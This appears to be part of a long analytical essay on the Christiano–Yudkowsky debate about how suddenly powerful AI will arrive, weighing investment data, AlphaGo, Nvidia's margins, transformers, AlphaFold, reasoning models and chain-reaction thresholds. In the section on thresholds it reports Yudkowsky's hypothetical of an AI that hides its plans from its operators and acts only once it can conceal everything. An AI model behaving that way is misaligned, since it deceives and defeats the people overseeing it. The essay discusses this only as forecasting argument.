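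Covid gave him a better example, though it concerns factories more than share prices. In his fictional world, vaccine factories stand ready before a pandemic begins because somebody has worked out how profitable they would be. Nobody had built such spare factories on Earth. However, his fictional world also has no price ceilings on vaccines. A real investor could have foreseen the need and still decided not to invest, expecting governments to hold the price down. The obstacle would then be Arrow's problem, that the investor can't collect the profit, rather than a failure to spot the opportunity.

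Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about options, contracts that pay out if a price moves sharply. Yudkowsky noted that protection against wild market moves isn't cheap and thought AI forecasts should also allow for wild behavior. Christiano replied that markets jump much less often than option prices suggest. Options cost more partly because people value money more when markets have crashed. He offered to sell Yudkowsky protection against sharp rises at better odds than the market's.

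None of this settles much about AI, because investors who misjudge a share's value by a few percent may still be right about which of two technologies deserves ten times the money. But Yudkowsky's comparison shows that Christiano can't assume investment will be early and well aimed just because investors are clever and want to get rich.

### The Wright brothers and the main spending

Yudkowsky had ended the September 15 exchange with a comparison closer to research. He thinks many technologies began as unprecedented prototypes within big fields, because the best investment was not where most of the money was going. His example is the Wright brothers' Flyer, built when most of the world's spending on machines for travel went into other vehicles. Similarly, he argues, a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the decisive system comes from a prototype outside the mainstream.

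Money also went to the wrong project within aviation. The US War Department gave $50,000 to Samuel Langley, whose aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903.

Christiano replied that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as it improved. The first flight lasted 12 seconds. He thinks the need for so much improvement is closely related to why so few people were working on aircraft. In his view, jumps do happen in fields where few people work, but they usually lead to performance that is not very important yet. By the time the technology matters, many more people have joined, and their spending has used up the easy gains.

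The atomic bomb fits this pattern less well, and Christiano treats it as the outer limit of what he finds plausible. He first said that the country that built it was nearly outspending the rest of the world on weapons, then corrected himself. The United States accounted for about 35 percent of world munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project for only a couple of percent of the American total. On those figures, the bomb took less than 1 percent of world munitions spending. That supports Yudkowsky's point about prototypes developed outside the main areas of investment more than Christiano's point about size, although the project cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money and was far larger than the Wright brothers' work on the airplane.

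Yudkowsky also imagined an AI project that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about a particular technique. Christiano expects this to happen all the time to individual projects, but not at the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. A project that suddenly starts working may only have caught up with them. He accepts that a newcomer's method could improve faster than everyone else's, but bets that people will start using it while it is still slightly worse than what it replaces.

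His reply is weak because it assumes that investors can tell what matters, which Yudkowsky disputes. Few people work on a thing when most people think it is unimportant, and they are usually right. The small size of a field is therefore good evidence that success there won't matter much, but only to the extent that investors can recognize secrets, the cases in which most people are wrong.

### How far ahead of its time was AlphaGo?

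AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the example on which the two men have the most data. Christiano first measured progress in stones, the handicap that a stronger Go player gives a weaker one. Programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and in 2012 the best played like a strong amateur. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional came about four years later and was four or five stones better, so by this measure it roughly matched the trend.

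But DeepMind kept improving the program. Its successor, which Christiano calls AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones, putting it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those to additional computing power and suggested it was "6 years ahead of schedule".

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked for a unit that made the result seem predictable, so he asked for Elo ratings instead. On the Elo scale, the gap between two players' ratings implies how they should score against each other, and a player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 76 percent. Christiano said that the graph behind his trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, a gain that would have taken 16 years at that rate. It arrived after about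 five years, which made it 11 years early.

He then subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware it used while playing. He also thought that testing programs against versions of themselves exaggerates large gaps, and so arrived at seven to nine years. He later added to the same message that his best guess was about ten years, and agreed that this is "just a lot bigger than 5".

Christiano's estimate of a ten-year jump had moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's view of the case. A week earlier, he had said that such jumps were "more like a few years". He still attributed the jump to the neglect of Go, so he still didn't expect a similar one in a field as crowded as he thinks AI will become. He noted that even DeepMind's first prototype involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt. He also said that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero did, the takeoff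 would be extremely fast.

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from AlphaGo. Other companies were investing billions in better software at the time, yet a team of about 15 people with Google's hardware got far ahead in one area. He did not remember anyone in the field saying a year in advance that a program would soon beat the best Go players. Professional-grade forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed. He suspects that after any surprise, people find a trend line that would have predicted it.

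That suspicion is fair, but a trend line drawn in 2014 partly guards against it. We would also expect the jump in Go if well-funded researchers had ignored the game because solving it earned almost nothing. But investors know that a strong AI system would earn a great deal, so Go is a good precedent for AI only if they overlook the right approach to AI as thoroughly as they once overlooked Go.

### How suddenly the money has arrived

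Christiano told Yudkowsky that his own view "gets more like your view" if people jump from $100 billion of research and development in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Such a jump would recreate the situation in Go on a vast scale. He thought it would be hard, though possible, to pull ahead of an industry already investing hundreds of billions.

The nearest public figures are for capital spending, mostly on data centers and the chips in them. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report, says Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $257.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $496.7 billion in the same months of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives a slightly higher figure for 2026 and says the companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Bank of America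 expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Spending has therefore been nearly doubling each year, which is fast but well short of the leap in Christiano's example, where one year's spending is ten times all earlier spending combined. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending since they were founded at more than $2 trillion, including their plans for 2026. About $1.5 trillion of that came before 2026, so the plans for 2026 come to about half of all earlier spending.

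These capital spending totals include warehouses as well as data centers, and many of the data centers serve customers who have nothing to do with AI research. Spending on AI research could therefore have jumped more or less sharply than the totals. The companies are close to the limit of what they can pay for themselves, since their operations brought in $498 billion in the same nine months. Another doubling would require a lot of borrowing, and lenders might ask harder questions about how the money is used.

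In 2021 Yudkowsky also said that once particular projects to build human-level AI passed $50 billion, an outside observer could fairly start to think, weakly, that the world looked more like Christiano's. Company-wide budgets don't show how much any one project costs, but totals of this size make projects on that scale much more plausible. They don't show whether the money is going to the right approach. If today's language models are not on the path to the valuable system, every figure above could be correct and Yudkowsky's $1 billion test could still succeed.

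### The early bet on scale

Language models once looked like a minor branch of AI research. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as any comparable model before it. Google researchers had published the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017. Google had far more money and computing power, yet OpenAI was the company that bet on making a general-purpose model of this kind so much larger.

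This counts against the idea that every promising approach has several eager backers from the start. The design and OpenAI's measurements showing that language models improved predictably with size were both public, so richer companies could read them. But OpenAI had a belief that few others held strongly enough to spend money on, which is a secret in Thiel's sense.

The computing for GPT-3 cost only millions of dollars, however. OpenAI did on a small scale roughly what Yudkowsky's test describes at $1 billion. By the spring of 2022, within two years, several companies, including Google, had trained larger models, well before anyone had built the strong system. Christiano's view allows for a jump like that. In the September conversations, he said that the route forward was becoming clearer to more and more people as the field grew, although not yet as clear as in semiconductors. Yudkowsky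 answered that he "sure wasn't imagining there was a roadmap to AGI".

The episode would have been stronger evidence against the market argument if GPT-3 had been only one step away from the strong system. Two years is a short time for rivals to notice a mistake, but it is longer than the six months in Christiano's own funding example.

### Nvidia's margin

In 2021, Christiano said that Nvidia sold its graphics chips, which most AI developers use, at ten times what they cost to make, and that the markup reflected its lead over other chip designers. Yudkowsky remarked that such a markup seemed odd given Christiano's view of the world. Christiano replied that the lead had not been worth much, because Nvidia had historically sold few chips for purposes other than games. He expected competitors to catch up, pointed to how quickly Google had done so with its own AI chips, and predicted that "nvidia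 can't maintain that markup".

Christiano acknowledged that he had made the same bet over the previous year by holding other semiconductor companies instead of Nvidia, and that they had risen 50 percent while Nvidia rose 70 percent. He also said he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for the market. Yudkowsky made no prediction of his own, and the two did not agree on a date for judging Christiano's.

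Nvidia's markup has not eroded in the five years since Christiano's prediction. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was about 65 percent in the financial year of the prediction. The later figures come from NVIDIA (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

| Quarter ending in October | Revenue | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of direct cost |
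|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | 3.9 |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 4.0 |

The last column follows from the margin, since a company that keeps 75 cents of each dollar sells at four times its direct cost. A tenfold markup would mean a margin of 90 percent, so Christiano must have meant particular AI chips and not the company as a whole. Part of the rise since 2021 comes from AI chips displacing less profitable gaming chips in Nvidia's sales. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, still well above the 2021 level.

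Christiano's explanation has held up less well than the prediction, which had no deadline. He thought Nvidia's lead had survived because the potential profits were small. They are now among the largest in business, and Nvidia still keeps about three quarters of its revenue after direct costs. Everyone can see these profits, but rivals have not been able to compete them away in five years.

Nvidia's durable lead weakens the market argument less than a hidden path would, because Nvidia sells its chips to many competing AI companies. It matters more for the step in which competition forces companies to release each system as soon as it is profitable. An AI developer with a lead that durable could hold back a profitable weaker version for years, like the company without rivals in the earlier example.

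## When the key advance is an idea that money cannot buy

Investors may look in the right place and still not get the strong system if it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Christiano's 2018 essay discusses this possibility as a search for "secret sauce", a key insight without which no realistic budget is enough. He answers that there are few such cases in history, and that AI applications so far have depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with counterexamples including fission weapons, AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and the transformer.

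### How an idea changes the break-even dates

Money can pay for more people to look for an idea, but it can't guarantee when they will find it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field is equally likely to find the key insight in any year and that the expected wait is 20 years. Suppose also that the rate of success grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because newcomers partly repeat each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers then cuts the expected wait to about 14 years. Cutting it to 2 years would take a hundred times as many people.

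With the original number of researchers, the chance of finding the idea within five years is 22 percent, and the chance of still not having it after 40 years is 14 percent. Doubling the number of researchers changes those chances to 30 percent and 6 percent, so an investor who pays for the extra researchers still can't predict in which decade the idea will arrive.

Meanwhile, computing keeps getting cheaper. In the earlier model, with a = 1 and b = 4, the half-quality version pays for itself from year 1 and the strong system from year 4. Those dates assume that people know how to build both. If both need the same missing idea, nobody can build either until someone discovers it, and by then several levels of quality may have become affordable. From the break-even equation, the highest quality that pays for itself in year t is q = 2^((t−4)/3), up to the strong system at q = 1.

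| Idea arrives in | Best system that pays at once | Further wait for the strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | q = 0.50 | 3 years |
| Year 2 | q = 0.63 | 2 years |
| Year 3 | q = 0.79 | 1 year |
| Year 4 or later | q = 1 | none |

In the last row, no weaker version comes first, even though cost still rises faster than value and every investor behaves as Christiano expects. But the table is based on the assumption that builders can make full use of the idea on the day they get it, and Christiano spends most of his reply attacking that assumption.

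### Computing power that is already in place

Large data centers built for some other kind of AI make a jump more likely. Suppose training the strong system takes 10^26 operations once somebody knows how. If the largest computer can do only 10^23 in a few months, the first attempt will be a thousand times too small, and the industry will need years to build bigger machines. If several companies already own computers that can do 10^26, one of them can go from a promising small test to the full-sized system in a single step. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg called this situation a hardware overhang.

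Big computers can also make the jump smaller. The first version of a new method is often very wasteful. If it needs a thousand times as much computing as the mature version will, people with large computers can run it and sell the poor results years before somebody makes it efficient enough for small ones. An overhang therefore enlarges the jump if the idea works well almost immediately, but gives weaker versions more time on the market if the idea takes years to refine.

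### Why new ideas tend to work badly at first

Christiano expects the refining to take years. In the September 2021 conversations, he said that innovations don't usually have big impacts because "they start small and then become more industry-like as they scale up". Cotra, restating his view, wrote that the first product of a big innovation is bad, like the Wright brothers' airplane, and takes a huge amount of work to become usable and then great. For AI, she took him to mean that researchers find the major ideas while systems are still fairly unintelligent, then spend a long time making the systems larger and adding routine improvements.

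Christiano said this sounded vaguely right. By "routine" he meant roughly predictable, and he thought deep learning had already reached that stage. In his view, new design changes mattered less than earlier ones, and a company could increasingly get the same benefit by making its model somewhat larger.

If he is right, the quality of a system depends on how long people have worked with the idea as well as on what they can afford. Somebody could have the idea in year 6 of the table, when the strong system would already be profitable, and still need five years to build that system, with weaker versions on sale in the meantime. An idea therefore defeats the market argument only if it comes late and can be perfected quickly.

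Yudkowsky wrote that "single architectural innovations are allowed to have large effects", and that the decisive system may be the first that really improves with more computing, or the first to reach what he calls the core of generality. He declined to discuss which ideas might do this because he doesn't want anybody to try them. His silence is consistent with his expectation that the result would kill everyone, but it leaves outsiders with only past ideas to judge by.

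### The transformer and the LSTM

Before 2017, most language systems used a design called the LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary of what it has read. A transformer compares the words in a passage with one another directly, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. In 2021 Christiano guessed that an LSTM with up-to-date refinements lagged about threefold behind a transformer at modeling language. A company could make up that lag by spending more, so on this estimate the transformer was useful but not indispensable.

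Yudkowsky asked whether the two designs converge at large enough scales. Christiano knew of only one good graph on the question, and he expected that careful tuning would let the older design keep up for longer.

Later research suggests that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models one by one and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. They then compared LSTMs and transformers at different sizes. By extrapolating the growing gap to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold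 gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

Suppose the advantage is threefold at some small scale and grows as the 0.2 power of computing (an exponent invented for illustration). It would then be about twelvefold with a thousand times more computing and nearly fiftyfold with a million times more. Christiano's guess could therefore be right for small models and far too low for large ones. The larger figures depend on extrapolation, though, since nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a modern language model.

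The transformer did not produce a sudden jump at first. Its inventors trained their best model on eight graphics chips for three and a half days, and it beat the previous record for English-to-German translation by about two points on a 100-point scale. The larger gains came over the following years as companies built bigger computers. Christiano expects this pattern, but it occurred because nobody yet had the bigger computers. If companies had already built them for LSTMs when somebody thought of the transformer, the first full-sized transformer could have delivered most of the advantage at once. If somebody had a comparable idea today, the data centers would already exist.

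Christiano also said that transformers came before people were testing systems on the tasks where transformers help most. Yudkowsky was happy with that. He thinks that when the decisive technology appears, it might make little difference to the tasks people care about, while improving much faster on tasks that few people are watching.

### AlphaFold 2

Every two years, research groups enter a blind test to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A score near 100 means nearly every part of the protein is in the right place. On the hardest set of proteins, the best typical score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

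Yudkowsky emphasized how much the second AlphaFold shocked specialists who had already been surprised by the first. He wrote that its parts probably had precedents scattered around AI research, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them. In his view, the first AlphaFold foreshadowed the second but was not good enough to replace other ways of finding a protein's shape.

Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people had worked on the problem, and guessed its value was fairly small. He seems to have underestimated its scientific value. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of the program's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The commercial value is harder to judge, because a drug that starts from a predicted shape still needs years of trials.

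In July 2021, about eight months after the test results, a group led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group had heard an outline of DeepMind's method but wrote its own program. AlphaFold 2 shows that quality can jump sharply even when a weaker version existed two years earlier. But mostly academic groups had worked on the problem before DeepMind, so the jump may owe as much to a large, well-equipped team as to any one idea.

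### How quickly rivals copied reasoning models

Reasoning models test the argument in a field that already had many competitors. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. On a hard American mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-4o, solved about 12 percent of the problems. The preview solved about 45 percent, and the fuller version that OpenAI was still preparing solved 74 percent.

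The first version was strong in mathematics and programming, but people preferred GPT-4o's answers for some kinds of writing. The preview was also slower, cost more and could not browse the web. It had weaker precursors too. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better at arithmetic and logic when users ask them to write out the steps.

OpenAI did not publish its method, but this didn't protect its lead for long. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, and Alibaba and Google followed before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on the same mathematics competition, and let anyone download it and read how it worked. OpenAI had been ahead for about four months. Knowing that the approach worked, and roughly what it involved, was probably a large part of what its rivals needed.

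DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, plus about $5.6 million for the final training of the underlying language model. Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries. Even so, the new step was cheap compared with what companies had already spent on language models, and it produced a large improvement as soon as somebody got it to work. The overhang argument predicts this. Christiano's view predicts the rapid copying, which came from competitors who owned suitable language models for the same reason OpenAI did. Four months is long enough to sell a weaker version, but the strong system in Yudkowsky's scenarios might need less time than that.

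### What caused the jumps that AI Impacts found

AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 38 trends, which offer a broader test than a few famous cases. Its researchers gathered candidates from their own reading and other people's suggestions, and counted a jump as large if it equaled at least 100 years of past progress. The ten jumps had several kinds of causes.

| What changed | Events |
|---|---|
| Somebody built something much bigger or more powerful | Pyramid of Djoser, the ship Great Eastern, Paris Gun, George Washington Bridge |
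| A new kind of machine took over an old task | Two transatlantic telegraph cables, first nonstop transatlantic flight, first intercontinental missile |
| Somebody used a newly discovered physical effect | Nuclear weapons, a high-temperature superconductor |

The grouping is rough, because the bridge and the gun also needed new engineering. But only the advance in the last row needed an idea that no budget could have replaced. A rich government could have decided to build a bigger ship, but it could not have bought a fission bomb in 1930, because nobody had discovered fission yet.

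Superconductors show how fast such an idea can develop. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 to about 35 degrees above absolute zero, or 0.4 degrees a year. The 35-degree material belonged to a class of ceramics that few people had thought worth trying. Early in 1987, researchers found another ceramic of this class that worked at 93 degrees, a gain that would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate.

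A weaker version did come first, but only by about a year. Practical use took much longer because the new superconductors were brittle and hard to make into wire, and most hospital scanners kept using older ones that need more cooling. Yudkowsky would expect the sudden jump in the record temperature, and Christiano would expect the slow growth in usefulness. AI might not face a comparable delay, since a company can copy a program immediately without first solving a manufacturing problem.

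Two such events in 38 trends make sudden insights look rare, especially since the researchers were looking for jumps. But the study covers technologies from pyramids to missiles, so it can't show how likely a sudden insight is in AI. Someone who expects one could still argue that intelligence is more like fission than shipbuilding.

### Faster algorithms and a shared cause of ageing

A LessWrong reader responding to the 2018 essay suggested a mechanism for sudden jumps in software. Researchers may be solving some necessary problem with an algorithm from the wrong complexity class, so the work grows much too quickly as the problem gets bigger. For example, a simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. Better methods take about n × log2(n) steps, which makes them about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for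 a million. If the strong system depends on such a problem, and computers are already big enough, one discovery could suddenly make the system practical.

The reader proposed looking for discoveries that changed the complexity class and also made problems of the usual size about 100 times faster to solve. The speed requirement rules out Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which theoretically saves only a factor of about four on matrices with a thousand rows. Christiano asked for examples and said he knew of none with a significant economic impact. If such cases were common, he would probably change his view a lot, and even one would change it a bit.

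The reader's only example was an unpublished result from a niche academic field. When many people care about a problem, the reader explained, somebody has usually found a nearly optimal method already, so a jump of this size happens at most once or twice in history. Such jumps seem more common in the many problems that hardly anybody works on. The reader concedes a good deal to Christiano here, but leaves open whether AI researchers have already made the big jumps in their own field.

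The fast Fourier transform looks like the single example Christiano asked for. It breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and for about a thousand measurements it is roughly 100 times faster than the direct calculation. After James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965, it became a basic tool of digital signal processing. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out a version in 1805, long before there were computers to run it. By 1965 computers existed, so readers could use the idea immediately, but the industries that came to depend on it took decades to grow.

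The reader who bet in 2021 on a jump in the lifespan of mice had a different mechanism in mind, a shared cause behind many separate problems. In humans, for example, the adult death rate doubles with about every eight years of age. Suppose, for illustration, that five diseases each cause a fifth of deaths. Curing one lowers the death rate by 20 percent, which is like making everyone 2.6 years younger. Curing the next three in turn adds 3.3, 4.7 and 8 years. If the diseases instead have a common cause, removing four fifths of it brings the whole gain of nearly 19 years at once.

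The reader believed there was already evidence of such a common cause in ageing, and hoped it would suggest what evidence to look for in intelligence. Christiano's reply about poor first versions applies here too, since the first drug to act on the common cause might remove only a twentieth of it. A shared cause means many abilities would improve together, but they could still improve slowly.

### Byrnes's case for a late and sudden paradigm

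Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the strong system will come from a new approach to AI rather than from language models. He thinks the human cortex learns by a fairly simple method that researchers have not yet worked out. Once a system based on this method does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects turning it into a superintelligence to take perhaps zero to 30 person-years of further work. Sixty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in six months. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the corresponding figure at millions of person-years.

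Byrnes argues in part that language models became useful early because they learn to continue text that people wrote, so they pick up human skills directly. A system that has to work things out for itself would be more like AlphaZero, which started with no human games to copy. He thinks most of the work is in making such a system relevant at all, and that getting it past human level is comparatively easy. He also sees nothing that would slow researchers down at that point. If they got stuck on a detail of how the brain works, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

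Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are weak examples, because nobody was spending billions to improve either.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the main reply in the comments. He expects people to have a weaker version of the new approach before a complete one, and to combine it with language models, which would make it part of the existing trend. Language models also have a simple core, which he thinks one could explain in about 30 pages, yet they took many years to develop. He expects the new approach to work first on enormous computers, while it is perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. More than a year before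 anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody with a much larger cluster should be able to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

Greenblatt also used Go to estimate how long it takes to pass through the human range. Going from a skilled human player's level to a strongly superhuman one probably took 30 to 300 times more computing power. If the computing power available to a project quadruples every year, that increase takes about two and a half to four years. But a company that makes its first breakthrough on a small machine and already owns one 300 times larger could cross the range in a single training run. His estimate supports a gradual transition only if he is also right that the first successes will need the largest machines.

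Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at the time. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, each should have helped before the later ones were in place, so an AI with only some of them should have some value. A third commenter replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in useful steps, but someone who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Byrnes accepts that the new kind of system will work badly at first, but thinks this period may last only those few person-years.

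Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about what imitation could add to the new approach. Byrnes thinks mixing it in would be a hindrance, just as a person who automatically repeated what others say would understand less. He compared today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new approach to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the comparison holds, language models will be doing a substantial share of human work before the new approach overtakes them.

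This last point matters more to the market argument than the number of person-years, because a weaker version does not have to use the same method as the strong system. If language models have already transformed the economy, the strong system arrives in a changed world even if its inventors take only six months and do not build on language models. Byrnes's scenario is a fast takeoff only if language models stop improving or spreading before they have changed the world very much.

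## When a weaker version is worth nothing

The market argument fails if a system with most of the strong system's quality has almost none of its value. Christiano assumes the opposite in his 2018 essay. Yudkowsky called this a massively invalid step in a 2021 comment on the essay. He thought much of it appealed to an intuition that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact, and he saw no reason why it should.

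Yudkowsky argued that having most of the parts guarantees nothing about the effect. He didn't rule out that a precursor could have 10 percent of the impact, but he had trouble thinking of a clear case. He asked where the earlier company was that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. That example is weaker than it looks, because online shops with similar ideas competed for the same customers and Amazon won most of them. A fairer precursor to today's Amazon is the Amazon of 1997, which sold little except books and took in about $148 million that year. Yudkowsky also allowed that a whole industry, as opposed to a single company, sometimes makes money on the way to its final technology.

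### Where thresholds come from

A value threshold is a level of quality below which a system is almost useless and above which it is very useful. Such a threshold can exist because the system doesn't work at all without a particular part. A car with no steering wheel has well over 95 percent of a car's parts, but nobody would pay to ride in it. Yudkowsky has long suspected that intelligence is like this. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his earlier remark that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

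A threshold can also come from a process that has to sustain itself. If each person with a disease infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out, but if each infects 1.1 others, it spreads through the population.

A weaker version can also be worth nothing when a rival or a rule has to be overcome completely. In an auction, a bidder who offers 95 percent of the winning bid gets nothing. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that hides its plans from the people who run it. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would avoid anything suspicious until it was certain it could hide everything, and then it would act. Its behavior would change suddenly even if its skill at hiding improved gradually.

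A threshold weakens the market argument only if it lies close to the strong system. In the earlier model, with value proportional to quality, the half-quality version pays for itself from year 1 and the strong system from year 4. If systems below q = 0.3 earn nothing, both dates stay the same, but if the threshold is q = 0.9, the first system that anyone can sell arrives only five and a half months before the strong one. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that AI has a threshold close to the strong system, not just that it has thresholds somewhere.

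### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky's usual example of a self-sustaining process is nuclear fission. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. A single starting neutron leads to k neutrons, then k², then k³. If k is below 1, the total, including the first, is

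1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| Multiplication factor k | Total neutrons per starting neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | no limit |

At k = 0.999, each starting neutron yields about 1,000 in total, and the chain reaction dies out. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations until something stops the growth, such as a control rod or the fuel blowing apart.

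Yudkowsky used these two values against Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He agreed that an almost-working version of the first nuclear reactor came before the working one, which a team in Chicago completed in December 1942, but he said it came one hour before.

Christiano could reply using the same formula. A reaction just below the threshold is still useful if neutrons keep arriving from outside, because at k = 0.9 each one becomes ten. Suppose that human researchers are the outside supply, and that each idea, whether from a person or from AI, lets AI find 0.9 further ideas of equal worth. Research then moves ten times as fast as it would with people alone, although the AI could not keep it going by itself. Whether such an AI has time to change the world before k reaches 1 depends on how quickly k rises from 0.9.

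Growth just above the threshold can also be slow. After 100 generations, a reaction with k = 1.001 has only 22 percent more neutrons than one with k = 0.999. In a bomb, a generation lasts around ten billionths of a second, so this slow start makes no difference. It would matter a lot if a round of AI research took months. The Chicago reactor produced about half a watt on its first day. Enrico Fermi's team had predicted when it would start working from the rising neutron counts they measured as they stacked the layers. The atomic bomb took another two and a half years and most of the project's money.

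In the September 2021 conversations, Christiano suggested asking how long any given AI would take to reach runaway self-improvement without human help. His natural guess was that this time halves every year. Both men accepted that an AI able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Two years is nearly 9,000 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so on Christiano's guess the two AIs would arrive about 13 years apart. The slower AI would have finished long before anyone built the faster one. Christiano also argued that AI can be expected to take over its own improvement when it becomes about as fast as people at that work, because if it were much faster by then, it would have taken over earlier.

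Yudkowsky doubts that the time falls so smoothly. He doesn't think GPT-3 would ever succeed, even with about a billion times longer to think. Cotra suggested that both men expect the time to fall from infinity to some finite number, but that Yudkowsky expects the first finite number to be small while Christiano expects it to be large. Christiano thought this was probably their main disagreement. The neutron example can't settle it. The example shows that a small change in k can have unlimited effects, but not how fast k will change in AI or how long each generation will last.

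### What the first atomic bombs bought

Nuclear weapons crossed a threshold and were far more powerful than any earlier explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that the first bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per kilogram. The chain reaction made it possible to release nuclear energy, but the page attributes the size of the jump more to the gap between nuclear and chemical energy.

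The gain in explosive energy per dollar was much smaller. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, found that the first bombs brought little immediate improvement. The later AI Impacts page gives the following costs for the energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
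| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs made by 1946, including the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The evidence is thin, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The figures for conventional explosives include only the cost of the explosive, not the rest of the bomb or its delivery, so they make conventional bombing look cheaper than it was. One B-29 carried each atomic bomb to Japan, while the same energy in TNT would have filled about 2,000 B-29s.

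In a 2021 reply about the atomic bomb, Christiano pointed to the project's great cost and to America's large share of world spending on munitions. He thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions more dollars would have brought a significant but "not totally insane" improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. On this account, even the most extreme case in the history of technology fits his view fairly well, because a very large military power spent heavily and did not immediately get an extraordinary bargain.

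Just before this reply, Yudkowsky had asked whether Christiano would dismiss the bomb too. It arguably didn't change the outcome of the war, and Japan surrendered partly because it wrongly believed that the United States could drop one every week. Yudkowsky suspected that one could always find a graph on which nuclear weapons look unexceptional, for example by dividing all the destruction by all the industry's spending. Cost per ton is the right measure for an investor deciding whether a weaker version is profitable, but a poor measure of whether a weapon gives its owner a decisive advantage, since a government at war will pay a high price for one that does.

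Weaker nuclear weapons didn't come first, perhaps more because the bomb was discovered late than because it has a minimum size. With too little fuel the chain reaction dies out, so in the 1940s nobody could build a bomb a thousandth as powerful for a thousandth of the price. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* compares this to toothpaste that people can buy only in a large bucket. Such a minimum would normally make buyers wait until the whole bucket was worth its price. But the United States tried to build a bomb almost as soon as it realized that one was feasible, which suggests that bombs were worth building before anybody knew how.

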